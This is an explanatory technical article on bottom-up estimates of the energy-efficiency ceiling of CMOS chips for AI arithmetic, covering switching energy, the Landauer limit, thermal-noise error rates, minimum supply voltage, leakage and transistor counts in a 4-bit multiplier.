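# The maximum energy efficiency of CMOS chips for AI arithmetic: bottom-up estimates

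## What a ceiling on operations per joule measures

A computer chip's energy efficiency is how much computation it does per joule. For AI chips, the usual measure is arithmetic operations per joule, because training or running a neural network consists almost entirely of multiplying numbers and adding up the results. Nearly all of these chips use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor), the standard technology for digital circuits since the 1980s. Their efficiency has risen for decades, and a ceiling on operations per joule is an estimate of the highest efficiency they could reach, however well engineers designed them.

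The fullest attempt to calculate the maximum number of operations per joule is *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), by researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI. The paper estimates a ceiling of about 4.7×10^15 four-bit operations per joule.

### How a CMOS gate makes heat

A transistor on a chip is a switch in which the voltage on one terminal determines whether current can flow between two others. A logic gate is a small circuit of transistors that computes a simple function such as AND or NOT. CMOS gates combine two kinds of transistor that respond to the same voltage in opposite ways. In the simplest gate, the inverter, an upper transistor connects the output to the power supply and a lower one connects it to ground. A low input turns the upper transistor on and the lower one off, so the output rises to the supply voltage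 V, which represents a 1. A high input does the reverse, and the output falls to zero.

Once the output has settled, one of the two transistors is off and almost no current flows. CMOS replaced earlier circuits because those drew power even when they weren't computing. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), the switch to CMOS cut the power of a computation by a factor of more than 30.

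The cost comes when the output changes. The output wire and the transistors it feeds have a capacitance C, meaning that they take up a charge of C for every volt. Suppose the output starts at zero and the input goes low. Current flows in through the upper transistor until the output reaches V. By then a charge of CV has moved, and the supply has delivered all of it at the constant voltage V, so the supply has spent

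CV × V = CV².

The capacitance stores only half of this energy. Its voltage v rose from 0 to V as it charged, so the stored energy is the integral of Cv dv, or ½CV². The other half became heat in the upper transistor, which had a voltage of V − v across it; the integral of C(V − v) dv from 0 to V is also ½CV². When the input goes high, the lower transistor turns on, the charge drains to ground, and the stored energy becomes heat too. One full cycle of charging and discharging therefore turns CV² into heat.

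The result does not depend on the transistor's resistance or the time taken. *Power, Energy, and Energy-Delay*, a textbook chapter on the inverter, explains that a better transistor passes a larger current for a shorter time and produces the same heat. In the chapter's example, an output with a capacitance of 6 femtofarads (6×10^-15 farad) at 2.5 volts dissipates 37.5 femtojoules per cycle. At about 0.7 volts, typical of a present-day chip, the same capacitance would dissipate about 3 femtojoules. Lowering the voltage is the most effective way to save energy because the energy is proportional to the square of the voltage. But engineers cannot lower it freely, because a working gate must also restore weakened signals to a clean 0 or 1. *Reliable arithmetic circuits using less reliable (sub-digital) logic* (2026) describes how gates lose this ability at very low voltage.

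A factor of two causes some confusion in the literature. A single change of the output dissipates ½CV² as heat, by the derivation above (also given in LibreTexts' *Speed and power in CMOS circuits*), and a full cycle dissipates CV². Ho and colleagues drop the ½ from their wire formula to count both charging and discharging, which in effect assumes that every wire they count does both once per operation. A wire that changed only once would dissipate half as much, a small difference in an estimate uncertain by a factor of about five either way.

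A logic gate uses almost no energy while its output stays the same, so the energy of a calculation depends on the numbers in it. On Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, Bhalachandra and colleagues multiplied two matrices of 16,384 by 16,384 numbers, once with fixed values and once with random ones. The random case drew 67% more power and ran about 4% slower, according to the summary in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), so it used roughly 1.7 times the energy for the same number of operations. The original paper, *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), hypothesizes that random inputs flip more bits from one clock cycle to the next. If so, no chip has a single figure for operations per joule, and a ceiling has to assume a typical share of transistors switching in each cycle. Engineers call that share the activity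 factor and often take it to be about 10%.

### Counting operations

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, which are stored as a sign, an exponent and a string of significant digits called the mantissa. The basic step of a neural network is the multiply-accumulate (MAC), which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. Chip makers count each MAC as two FLOP. Multiplying an M×K matrix by a K×N matrix takes M×N×K MACs, or 2×M×N×K FLOP (NVIDIA, *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*).

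FP16, FP8 and FP4 store each number in 16, 8 and 4 bits. FP8 comes in two layouts on Nvidia's chips, one with four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, the other with five and two. FP4 can encode only sixteen values. Shorter numbers take much less work to multiply, because schoolbook multiplication pairs every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so the work grows with the square of the length. Ho and colleagues use this rule to convert between formats, counting one 16-bit operation as sixteen 4-bit ones.

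Real chips gain less than the square rule predicts. The H100, the chip that followed the A100, does arithmetic twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16, according to NVIDIA (2022). The rule would predict a factor of four at equal power. It describes an ideal multiplier, but moving a number takes energy roughly in proportion to its length, so a chip that spends much of its energy on movement will fall short of the rule.

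Efficiency can be expressed as FLOP per joule, FLOP per second per watt, or joules per operation. The first two are equal because a watt is a joule per second, and the third is their inverse. A chip that performs 10^12 FLOP per joule uses one picojoule (10^-12 joule) per operation, and one that performs 10^15 uses one femtojoule (10^-15 joule).

The H100 is the usual baseline. NVIDIA lists it at 1,979 trillion FP16 operations per second with a maximum power of 700 watts, but an asterisk hangs on the first number. The company's datasheet, NVIDIA (2024), explains that starred rates assume sparsity, a feature that doubles the nominal speed when a matrix has zeros in a regular pattern, and that the rates halve without it. The dense rate is 989.4 trillion. So

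989.4×10^12 FLOP/s ÷ 700 W ≈ 1.4×10^12 FLOP/J,

or 0.7 picojoule per operation and 1.4 picojoules per multiply-accumulate. At that rate a product of two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices, about 1.1 trillion FLOP, takes a little over a millisecond and 0.8 joule. Anyone who mixes up sparse with dense rates, or FLOP with MACs, is off by a factor of two, and by four if the errors compound.

This baseline divides one rated maximum by another, so it describes the chip at its best and is a poor guide to its efficiency on any particular program. The H100 is not the most efficient chip: Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) listed Meta's MTIA at up to 2.1×10^12 operations per joule. The H100 is useful because Ho and colleagues compared their ceiling with it.

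### Why the Landauer limit is not the ceiling

Physics does set one absolute minimum on computing with irreversible steps. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit must release heat of at least

kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9×10^-21 joule. (Ho and colleagues print 4×10^-21, which is kT without the ln 2. The slip is harmless at their level of precision.)

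Before erasure the bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is 0 in either case. But the laws of physics never merge two distinct states of an isolated system into one (the starting premise of a formal proof in Frank (2018), *Generalized Reversible Computing*), so the lost distinction must survive outside the bit. It ends up as disorder in the surroundings, which means that heat is released into them.

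An H100 uses about 250 million times the Landauer limit on one FP16 operation, but this ratio doesn't measure how much efficiency could improve. The limit is the minimum energy for erasing one bit, so it gives a minimum for an operation only once the erasures in that operation are counted. The more serious problem is that a CMOS gate discards the charge on its output whether or not any information is lost with it. A wire that carries a bit across a chip erases nothing, so its Landauer minimum is zero, yet it uses CV² of energy per cycle like everything else on the chip. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) puts the share of energy that conventional chips lose in wires and the amplifiers along them at 30 to 60%.

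Thermal noise would also make a switch running at the Landauer limit flip at random. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the practical floor for dependable logic at around 100 kT per switching event. A circuit discards even more than that. Frank expected the CV² of a whole circuit node, including everything attached to it, to level off at 1,000 to 2,000 electronvolts, about 56,000 to 110,000 times the Landauer limit. The limit is a true floor, but it is too far below the energy real circuits use to be much help to a chip designer.

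### Extending a trend or adding up parts

One could try to forecast efficiency without this physics. Epoch AI found that the best AI hardware has become about 40% more efficient each year, doubling roughly every two years, and its 2026 topic page *AI energy use* still gives that rate. Extrapolating this trend gives a figure for any future year, but it doesn't show why improvement would stop.

Extrapolated trends have misled the chip industry before. Leakage, the current that seeps through transistors when they are off, grew from about 0.01% to about 10% of switching power as chip features shrank from 1 micrometre to 0.1 micrometres. In the early 2000s the industry's roadmap projected that leakage would dominate power use by the end of the decade. That did not happen. Ho and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that leakage accounted for less than 2% of a processor's energy, and they point to the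 spread of FinFETs, transistors with a raised, fin-shaped channel that leak far less.

A bottom-up estimate instead sets a minimum for each energy use in an operation, adds the minimums, and inverts the sum. This gives a ceiling but doesn't predict when chips will reach it. The method's main attraction is that critics can dispute its inputs one at a time. Its characteristic weakness is that leaving out any energy use makes the ceiling too high.

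### Which machines the ceiling covers

The term "CMOS" is loose, so Ho and colleagues devote an appendix to defining it. Their ceiling covers processors that compute digitally, represent information by electric charge, discard that charge irreversibly, and keep memory separate from logic, with a bus between them. The definition excludes engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotube wires, but includes FinFETs and practically every AI chip on sale when they wrote.

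The definition excludes analog chips, optical connections, devices that use electron spin, and in-memory computing, where the memory cells themselves do the arithmetic. By the paper's account, the most important exclusion is reversible computing. A reversible circuit recovers most of the energy on its wires for reuse. Losing information always produces heat, so the circuit can approach full recovery only if none of its steps lose information. It could be built from ordinary CMOS transistors, but the ceiling doesn't cover it because it moves charge differently. In the CV² derivation, energy was lost because the full supply voltage was applied to an uncharged capacitance. If the supply voltage instead rises slowly along with the output voltage, V − v stays small and the circuit produces little heat.

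The boundary is less clear for circuits that tolerate errors. Neural networks might run below the 100 kT floor because they can tolerate some wrong bits, according to the 2026 paper that the floor comes from. Sub-digital logic also uses CMOS gates, but at voltages where they no longer restore degraded signals. Neither approach clearly violates any of the appendix's criteria, but both would make circuits less reliable than the appendix assumes for its numbers.

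The estimate also assumes a temperature of 300 kelvin, within a range from 0 to 100°C. Colder chips leak less current, but the National Research Council judged that refrigeration usually uses more energy than it saves, except perhaps in very large computing centres.

### The energy sum

For machines of this kind, the energy of one operation is

E = E_switching + E_wires + E_memory + E_leakage,

and the ceiling is 1/E with each term at its minimum. Switching energy is the heat per transistor switch times the number of switches. Wire energy is capacitance per unit length, times length, times the number of wires, times V². Memory energy is the cost of fetching a number divided by the number of operations the chip does with it before fetching another. Leakage energy is the power that seeps away divided by operations per second.

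Ho and colleagues count the energy of memory access as wire energy, because fetching a number mostly means charging long wires. But their minimum wire length includes only the wires inside the arithmetic unit, so memory needs its own term or the estimate will leave it out.

The energy terms add, so the largest one mostly determines the ceiling. If switching alone would allow 10^16 operations per joule and wires alone 10^15, the two together allow about 0.9×10^15. Making switching ten times more efficient would then raise the ceiling only to about 0.99×10^15.

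The paper's rough energy estimates for chips of its time show how unequal the terms are. An attojoule (aJ) is 10^-18 joule. DRAM is the main memory outside the processor's logic.

| Event | Energy | Place in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Switching one gate | 100 aJ to 100 fJ | Switching |
| One FP16 operation, counted as logic | about 150 fJ | Switching |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 fJ | Wires |
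| Fetching one bit from DRAM | about 5 pJ | Memory |
| Leakage of one transistor in 100 picoseconds | about 1 aJ | Leakage |
| Short-circuit current in one inverter | 20 fJ | Dropped |
| Storing one bit in DRAM | 10 fJ | Dropped |

Fetching a 16-bit number from DRAM takes about 80 picojoules by these figures, more than a hundred times the energy the H100 uses per operation. So the H100 can reach its rated efficiency only by using each number it fetches many times.

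Every transistor leaks all the time, although leakage looks negligible in the table. At 10 nanoamperes each, the H100's 80 billion transistors would waste 520 watts. With the much lower leakage reported for FinFETs, the total falls to about a hundredth of a watt, and Ho and colleagues conclude that they can neglect the term as long as the supply voltage stays high enough. But cutting the voltage without losing speed means lowering the threshold at which transistors turn on, and each 100 millivolts off the threshold multiplies leakage by about ten. The National Research Council estimated that, for a given speed, a chip is most energy-efficient when leakage is roughly 30% of the switching power. That addition is noticeable but well inside the paper's margin of error.

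The paper leaves out two sources of energy loss. One is short-circuit current, which flows briefly while a gate switches, when both of its transistors are partly on and connect the supply directly to ground. Ho and colleagues expect it to change the estimate by a factor of 1.5 at most. The textbook chapter supports them. It puts the current's share of energy use below 10% in a well-matched circuit. The current disappears once the supply voltage is below the sum of the two transistors' threshold voltages, and a chip built for efficiency would run at low voltage anyway.

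The case for leaving out bit storage is weaker. The paper omits it because storage uses much less energy than switching or leakage, and 10 femtojoules per bit is small beside the H100's 0.7 picojoule per operation. At the ceiling, though, a four-bit operation uses only about 0.2 femtojoule in total, and storing a single bit today takes about fifty times that. Storage can be safely left out only if its energy use also falls far below today's level, or if each stored bit is used in a great many operations.

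## The least energy for one transistor switch

For the heat from one transistor switch, the first factor in the switching term, Ho and colleagues use a range of 3×10^-20 to 10^-18 joule. A gate on a present-day chip uses 10^-16 joule or more, so reaching even the top of the range would require at least a hundredfold improvement. Thermal noise makes this difficult because it corrupts signals that carry too little energy. Lowering the supply voltage far enough to save that much energy also makes gates slow and leaky.

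### Thermal noise and the error rate

Heat keeps the charges in a circuit jostling about, so the voltage on every wire fluctuates slightly around its intended value. Now and then a fluctuation is large enough to turn a 0 into a 1. At temperature T, a fluctuation of energy E occurs with a probability of roughly

p = exp(−E/kT).

The probability p that a switching event gives the wrong result falls tenfold for every 2.3 kT added to E, the energy that separates a 0 from a 1.

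DeBenedictis and Zima (2015) derive the same formula from communication theory in *Error-Corrected Computing*. A noisy channel needs at least kT ln 2 of energy to carry one bit, however wide its frequency band. A signal that would arise by chance with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. If the signal's energy E is kT ln 2 per bit, then p = exp(−E/kT).

How small p has to be depends on how often the chip switches. Take a chip with 3×10^11 transistors, 10% of which switch in each cycle of a 2 GHz clock. That makes 6×10^19 switching events a second and 1.9×10^27 a year. To make fewer than one error a year, the chip needs

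E > kT ln(1.9×10^27) ≈ 63 kT ≈ 2.6×10^-19 J.

The details change this figure little because they enter through a logarithm. If a thousand such chips were allowed one error a year between them, each switch would need only 7 kT more. DeBenedictis and Zima calculated 71 kT for a supercomputer that runs for three years at 10^18 operations a second, with 100,000 gate operations in each that could spoil the answer.

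The literature usually puts the least energy for one transistor switch at 30 to 100 kT. DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues (2016), in *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing*, trace this range to the 1970s, when Rolf Landauer and others tried to find out whether real machines could compute with energies near kT. At 30 kT the example chip would make more than five million errors a second, and at 100 kT it would make one in about 10^16 years. Almost all of this energy is needed for reliability, and very little for erasing information. In the paper that accompanies their slides, DeBenedictis and colleagues calculate a Landauer minimum of 0.82 kT for an AND gate with random inputs.

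The formula is imprecise because it doesn't specify which energy E stands for. Thermal noise on a capacitance C has a standard deviation of √(kT/C) volts. In their slides, DeBenedictis and Zima equate E with CV², but they also quote a rule that a signal eight standard deviations high has an error probability of about 10^-15. At that voltage, CV² is 64 kT, so with E = CV² the formula gives an error probability of exp(−64), or about 10^-28. The two rules roughly agree only if E is the stored energy, ½CV².

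A real gate also tolerates less noise than this assumes, because it misreads its input once noise moves the voltage about halfway to the other value. To limit the example chip to one error a year, half the supply voltage would have to equal nearly 11 standard deviations of the noise. The stored energy would then be about 240 kT, or 10^-18 joule, the top of Ho and colleagues' range.

The bottom of their range is harder to defend. They start from the Landauer limit, add one or two orders of magnitude for reliability, and then widen the result to include published estimates between 3×10^-20 and 6×10^-19 joule. The lower figure is only 7 kT, at which the error formula gives about one failure in 1,400 switches, too many for any conventional chip to work. The midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale, 1.7×10^-19 joule or 42 kT, is more reasonable. The example chip would then make about forty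 errors a second. A neural network could probably tolerate that many arithmetic errors, but a single wrong bit in a memory address or an instruction can do much more damage.

### Correcting errors instead of preventing them

A chip could also run below 63 kT and correct the resulting errors. DeBenedictis and Zima show in *Millivolt Switches Will Support Better Energy-Reliability Tradeoffs* that the obvious method, doing everything twice and comparing the results, gains nothing.

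Suppose a circuit has N gates whose errors would reach the output, each with signal energy E. Its error probability is N exp(−E/kT). With two copies, an error goes undetected if the same gate fails in both, which has probability N [exp(−E/kT)]². But two copies use twice the energy, and halving the signal energy to compensate raises the probability to N [exp(−E/2kT)]² = N exp(−E/kT), the same as for a single circuit. So a check can save energy only if it uses less energy than the calculation it checks.

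Residue arithmetic meets that condition. It represents a whole number by its remainders after division by several numbers, no two of which share a factor greater than 1. *Memory System Design for Ultra Low Power, Computationally Error Resilient Processor Microarchitectures* (Srikanth, Rabbat and colleagues) gives an example with the divisors 3, 5, 2 and 7. The number 13 leaves remainders of 1, 3, 1 and 6, and 14 leaves 2, 4, 0 and 0. Adding each pair and taking remainders again gives 0, 2, 1 and 6, which are the remainders of 27. Subtraction and multiplication work the same way. Two extra divisors, such as 11 and 13, provide two redundant remainders, which let a circuit find and correct any single wrong remainder.

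Adding two spare remainders for every four increases the energy by about 50%. DeBenedictis and Zima estimate that, with larger divisors suited to 32-bit numbers, the energy per signal could fall from 71 kT to about 25 kT. Even with the energy for the spares included, this would roughly halve the total.

Agarwal, Cook and colleagues (2016) arrived at about the same figure in *Energy efficiency limits of logic and memory*. Weaker signals cause more errors, and correcting them takes more energy, so the total energy is lowest at an intermediate signal energy. They looked for this minimum and found correction methods whose energy limit is about half that of current approaches.

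A factor of two is small compared with the uncertainty in the ceiling, and it would be hard to achieve. According to Srikanth and colleagues, a core that corrects its own errors takes up twice the area of an ordinary one and runs about 20% slower, even before counting memory accesses. If it has to convert its remainders to binary for every memory access, it runs two to three times slower. It also needs transistors that switch quickly at a few tens of millivolts, which ordinary CMOS transistors cannot do. Splitting numbers into remainders would also gain little here, because the ceiling assumes four-bit numbers, which are already short.

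### How far today's gates are from the noise limit

A gate that uses 10^-16 joule uses about 24,000 kT, so thermal noise does not limit chips now. Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, put the minimum energy of a gate in the "3 nm" generation of chips at about 5×10^-18 joule, or 1,200 kT. They explain that a gate in a working circuit uses 30 to 40 times as much, or 1.5×10^-16 to 2×10^-16 joule, because its transistors are larger than the minimum and its output also has to charge wires and the inputs of several other gates.

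Frank and Edwards expect the energy on the industry's roadmap to stop falling around 2030 at 2×10^-16 joule, about half what chips used when they wrote. They think it could then fall by perhaps another factor of four before thermal noise becomes a problem in individual channels, the strips of silicon that carry a transistor's current. A complete gate would then use about 5×10^-17 joule, fifty times the upper end of Ho and colleagues' range.

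Part of this difference arises because Ho and colleagues count wires separately. The rest is a disagreement about how close a useful transistor can come to an ideal switch. Frank and Edwards scale down existing gates, including their overheads, whereas Ho and colleagues start from the physics of storing a bit.

Real circuits seem to be far from the ideal because their capacitance is too large. At 0.7 volts, an output that stores 2.6×10^-19 joule has a capacitance of about 10^-18 farad and holds fewer than five electrons. The inverter in the textbook example above had a capacitance several thousand times larger. Engineers cannot reduce capacitance that much, so most of the energy reduction would have to come from lowering the voltage.

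### The lowest voltage at which a gate works

Below a transistor's threshold voltage, the current falls exponentially as the gate voltage falls, because only electrons with enough thermal energy can cross the barrier inside the transistor. The subthreshold swing S is the change in gate voltage that changes this current tenfold. In a conventional transistor, S is at least (kT/e) ln 10, where e is the charge of an electron. The thermal voltage kT/e is about 26 millivolts at 300 kelvin, so the minimum S is about 60 millivolts.

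In 1972 Richard Swanson and James Meindl worked out the lowest supply voltage at which CMOS logic can function. They required an inverter to amplify small changes at its input, because a signal would fade as it passed from gate to gate if each gate weakened it.

Write φ for kT/e, and n for S divided by its minimum, φ ln 10, so that n is 1 for an ideal transistor. When both transistors in an inverter operate below threshold, the lower one carries a current proportional to

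exp(V_in/nφ) × [1 − exp(−V_out/φ)].

The upper transistor carries the same current with V − V_in in place of V_in and V − V_out in place of V_out. The output settles where the two currents are equal. Differentiating that equality at the midpoint, where input and output are both V/2, gives a gain of

[exp(V/2φ) − 1]/n.

The gain exceeds 1 only if V is greater than 2φ ln(1 + n). In the original symbols, the minimum is

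V = 2(kT/e) ln(1 + S/((kT/e) ln 10)).

For an ideal transistor this limit is 2(kT/e) ln 2, or 36 millivolts. Ho and colleagues correctly quote 36 millivolts but omit the "ln" from their formula, which would then give 104 millivolts. Zhai, Blaauw and colleagues include it in *Theoretical and Practical Limits of Dynamic Voltage Scaling* (2004) and get 48 millivolts for a swing of 90 millivolts, which is typical of the transistors they studied. Hwang gives the same ideal limit, 2(kT/e) ln 2, in *Supply-Voltage Scaling Close to the Fundamental Limit Under Process Variations* (2011), and built chains of 1,000 inverters to run near it.

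Zhai and colleagues simulated a chain of inverters at 48 millivolts. The chain still worked, although its internal signals swung by less than 30 millivolts. Ho and colleagues point out that at 36 millivolts, a transistor carries only about four times as much current when on as when off. They expect that in a processor, the circuitry needed to correct the resulting errors would cancel the energy savings.

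They use a range of 0.1 to 0.6 volts. The upper end is the roadmap's projection. They chose the lower end to be well above 36 millivolts but below the roughly 0.2 volts at which Zhai and colleagues found that energy use is lowest. They also cite a more cautious view that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, with 0.2 volts to keep leakage low and 0.3 volts to deliver enough current.

### Why the lowest voltage is not the most efficient

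Lowering the supply from 0.7 volts to 36 millivolts would cut CV² by a factor of nearly 400. Because of leakage, the total energy would fall much less, and below a certain supply voltage it would rise. Below the threshold voltage, the on-current falls exponentially as the supply voltage drops, so each gate takes exponentially longer to charge its output, and every idle gate on the chip leaks during that time.

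Zhai and colleagues simulated a chain of 50 inverters with a single signal running through it. As they lowered the voltage, the switching energy fell with the square of the voltage, while the leakage energy per pass rose. The total was lowest at about 200 millivolts, and leakage energy overtook switching energy at 180 millivolts.

Liu (2016), in *Device Challenges and Opportunities*, gives a formula for the trade-off. Consider a block of logic L gates deep, in which each output feeds f other gates of capacitance C. With an activity factor α, the energy of one operation is

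E = αLfCV² × [1 + (Lf/2α)/(I_on/I_off)],

where I_on and I_off are the currents of a transistor that is on and off. The 1 in the brackets stands for switching and the second term for leakage. Liu gives typical values of 15 to 40 for L, 3 to 8 for f, and 0.1% to 10% for α. With 30 gates in a row, four gates on each output and 10% activity, the leakage equals the switching energy when the on-current is 600 times the off-current.

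The most efficient voltage is higher for circuits that are idle more of the time. The 50-inverter chain had a signal in every cycle, which is the maximum activity for such a circuit. By Zhai and colleagues' condition for minimum energy, the same chain at 10% activity would be most efficient at a little over 0.3 volts. Deeper logic also raises the most efficient voltage, because more gates leak while the signal passes through.

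The minimum energy does not depend on the threshold voltage, provided the circuit runs below threshold. A higher threshold reduces the leakage current, but it reduces the on-current by the same factor, so the circuit takes proportionally longer to switch and loses the same energy to leakage. Zhai and colleagues confirmed this in simulation. At these voltages, a transistor designed to leak less saves no energy unless it also has a smaller subthreshold swing.

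### A processor measured at three voltages

Intel built an experimental single-core processor to test operation at low voltage. It had 6 million transistors on 2 square millimetres of silicon and was made in Intel's 32-nanometre process. Borkar (2016) reports its speed and efficiency in *Energy Efficient Electronics System Challenges & Opportunities*, and De breaks down its power consumption in *Energy Efficient Computing in Nanoscale CMOS*.

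| Logic voltage | Clock | Power | Million instructions per second per watt | Share of power spent switching logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 V | 915 MHz | 737 mW | 1,240 | 81% |
| 0.45 V | 60 MHz | 10 mW | 5,830 | 53% |
| 0.28 V | 3 MHz | 2 mW | 1,500 | 4% |

Efficiency rose 4.7-fold as the voltage dropped from 1.2 to 0.45 volts, then lost most of that gain at 0.28 volts. Between 1.2 and 0.45 volts, the energy used to switch logic in each cycle fell by a factor of about 7.4, close to the 7.1 predicted if energy follows the square of the voltage. Total efficiency improved by less, mostly because of leakage. At 0.28 volts the logic used very little energy to switch, but the chip ran at 3 megahertz and leaked throughout each long cycle.

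The memory on the chip never ran below 0.55 volts. Liu explains that small mismatches between the transistors in a memory cell make it unstable at low voltage, so memory needs more voltage than logic. De reports that the fastest sample of the chip leaked 7.5 times as much as the slowest, so the best voltage varies from chip to chip.

Specialised circuits can gain more efficiency from a lower voltage than a general-purpose processor does. Borkar also reports results for a 65-nanometre chip for estimating motion in video that was 9.6 times more efficient at 0.32 volts than at its normal voltage.

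The Intel core ran about 15 times slower at 0.45 volts than at 1.2 volts, so matching one fast core would take 15 slow ones and 30 square millimetres of silicon instead of 2. Together they would use about 160 milliwatts instead of 737. This works only if the program splits into parallel parts, which matrix multiplication does very well. *Practical Strategies for Power Efficient Computing Technologies* estimates that parallel programs could gain a factor of about eight in efficiency at intermediate voltages without losing overall speed.

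Customers probably wouldn't pay for the extra silicon. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. Cutting that electricity bill by a factor of 4.7 would save less than $2,400. If making up the lost speed took 14 extra chips, each would have to cost less than about $170. The exact trade-off would differ for an H100, which already runs below 1.2 volts, and the chip's price is far above the cost of making it. But as long as hardware costs much more than electricity, chip makers will choose voltages well above the most efficient one. The chip with the most operations per joule would therefore be a slow, large one that few customers would want at present prices.

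Liu notes that parallelism also stops saving energy once every core runs at its minimum energy per operation. Beyond that point, more speed requires more cores at the same energy per operation, so power rises in proportion to speed.

Newer transistors follow the same pattern. Frank and Edwards modelled the devices on the industry's roadmap from 2022 to 2037 and found the voltage that gave the most switching for a given power. It was near the threshold voltage when power was plentiful and roughly half the threshold when power was very low. At that lower voltage, conventional logic did up to about 25 times as much switching per watt as at standard voltage, but at a small fraction of the speed.

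### Whether leakage is negligible at 0.1 volts

Ho and colleagues leave leakage out of their model, assuming the supply voltage stays high enough to justify this, but the low end of their voltage range does not meet that condition.

They compared the leakage power and dynamic power of a chip with 80 billion transistors running at the speed of an H100, but no such chip could reach that speed at 0.1 volts. Even with an ideal swing of 60 millivolts for each tenfold change in current, the on-current is at most 10^(100/60), or about 46, times the off-current. They take today's off-current to be around 10^-13 ampere per transistor, so the on-current would be below 5×10^-12 ampere. At 0.1 volts, a 63 kT signal holds a charge of about 5×10^-18 coulomb, which that current takes about a microsecond to move. With 15 gates in a row, the clock could run at about 60 kilohertz, compared with 1.83 gigahertz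 for the H100.

The following figures for the effect on energy come from Liu's formula. They assume the most favourable of the typical values (10% activity, 15 gates in a row, three gates on each output) and an ideal swing.

| Supply voltage | Highest possible on/off current ratio | Leakage energy relative to switching energy | Total energy relative to 0.3 V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 V | 100,000 | 0.002 | 1 |
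| 0.2 V | 2,150 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| 0.15 V | 316 | 0.7 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 V | 46 | 4.8 | 0.65 |

The claim that leakage is negligible holds at 0.3 volts and is a tolerable approximation at 0.2. It fails at 0.1 volts, where leakage uses almost five times as much energy as switching and the chip would use less energy at a higher voltage. At the best voltage, about 0.16 volts, the circuit uses as much energy as a leak-free one would at just under 0.2. A model that assumes 0.1 volts and no leakage therefore underestimates the minimum energy by a factor of about four. Ho and colleagues use the voltage only in their wire term, so the error affects only that part of their estimate. A lower limit of 0.2 volts would fit the evidence better.

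They suggest that future transistors with much smaller leakage currents might make lower voltages possible. But the minimum energy doesn't depend on the threshold voltage, so running at 0.1 volts would be efficient only if the transistors had a smaller subthreshold swing.

### Transistors with a steeper switch

Chip makers ran into this limit in the early 2000s. Until then, they had lowered the supply and threshold voltages together as transistors shrank. Alon, Liu and Kuhn (2015) explain in *Energy efficiency limits of digital circuits based on CMOS transistors* that the threshold could not go much lower once leakage stopped being negligible, because the thermal voltage kT/e does not shrink with the transistor.

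*Minimum Energy Digital Computing With Steep Subthreshold Swing Tunnel FETs* shows that the most efficient supply voltage is proportional to the transistor's subthreshold swing, and that the minimum energy also falls as the swing shrinks. Halving the swing from 60 to 30 millivolts per decade, for example, would lower a circuit's most efficient supply voltage from 0.16 to 0.08 volts.

Tunnel transistors are designed to do this by letting electrons pass through an energy barrier instead of over it, which makes the thermal spread of their energies matter less. Another approach adds a ferroelectric layer to the gate, which amplifies the effect of the gate voltage inside the transistor. Srikanth and colleagues cite demonstrations of ferroelectric devices with a swing below 60 millivolts and a higher on-current than ordinary transistors. A steep swing is of little use if the transistor passes too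 little current when it is on, which has been a common weakness of the alternatives. *Bits&Chips' Nanowire transistor escapes the Boltzmann tyranny* describes a nanowire transistor that goes below the limit without major compromises.

It is unclear how many of these devices the ceiling covers. Ho and colleagues exclude ferroelectric gate materials, saying that these materials save energy by a different physical mechanism. But their voltage range extends to 0.1 volts, where a chip would need a device of this kind to be efficient.

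Mechanical switches would eliminate leakage because no current flows when they are open. Liu describes tiny relays in which the gate voltage pulls a movable electrode into contact. Chip makers could build them from the metal layers they already use for wiring, and Liu expects them to operate below 1 volt and each take up less than 0.1 square micrometre. But the electrode takes time to move, and surfaces that touch tend to stick.

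None of this was close to replacing ordinary transistors when Borkar surveyed the alternatives in 2016. He found no technology that could amplify signals, keep them clear of noise at room temperature and scale to smaller sizes. He expected any successor to take 10 to 15 years to mature once researchers had found it.

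## How many transistors switch for one operation

The other factor in the switching term is the number of transistor switches per operation, for which Ho and colleagues use a range of 30 to 3,000. The low end is for a multiplier alone, and the high end includes all the supporting circuitry of a working chip. They base both on a count of the transistors in a 4-bit integer multiplier.

### The transistors in a 4-bit multiplier

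The circuit does long multiplication in binary. It multiplies each bit of one 4-bit number by each bit of the other. The product of two bits is 1 only when both are 1, so an AND gate can do each of these 16 multiplications. The results form four rows, each one place to the left of the row above, and adders sum them into an 8-bit product. A half adder adds two bits, and a full adder adds three because it also takes a carry. The circuit needs four half adders and eight full adders.

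An AND gate takes 6 transistors, a half adder 12 and a full adder 28, so the total is

16 × 6 + 8 × 28 + 4 × 12 = 368.

Ho and colleagues reduce this to 300, since designing a circuit as a whole can often save a few transistors. An activity factor of 10% then gives 30 switches per operation. For the upper end, they assume that control logic and other overhead multiply the transistor count by ten, and that low activity reduces the number of switches very little.

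The middle of the range on a logarithmic scale is 300 switches per operation. At 1.7×10^-19 joule per switch, the midpoint of the estimated range, they use about 5×10^-17 joule. If switching were the only use of energy, a chip could perform 1.9×10^16 four-bit operations per joule.

### How busy the multiplier is

An activity factor of 10% suits a whole processor, most of which is idle in any given cycle. A multiplier that receives new numbers every cycle is much more active. If the input bits are random, an AND gate outputs 1 a quarter of the time, so its output changes from one cycle to the next with probability 2 × ¼ × ¾, or 3/8. The adders are about as active, and their outputs may flip more than once before settling because some carries arrive late. At an activity of 3/8, the transistors in a 300-transistor circuit would switch more than 110 times in total per multiplication.

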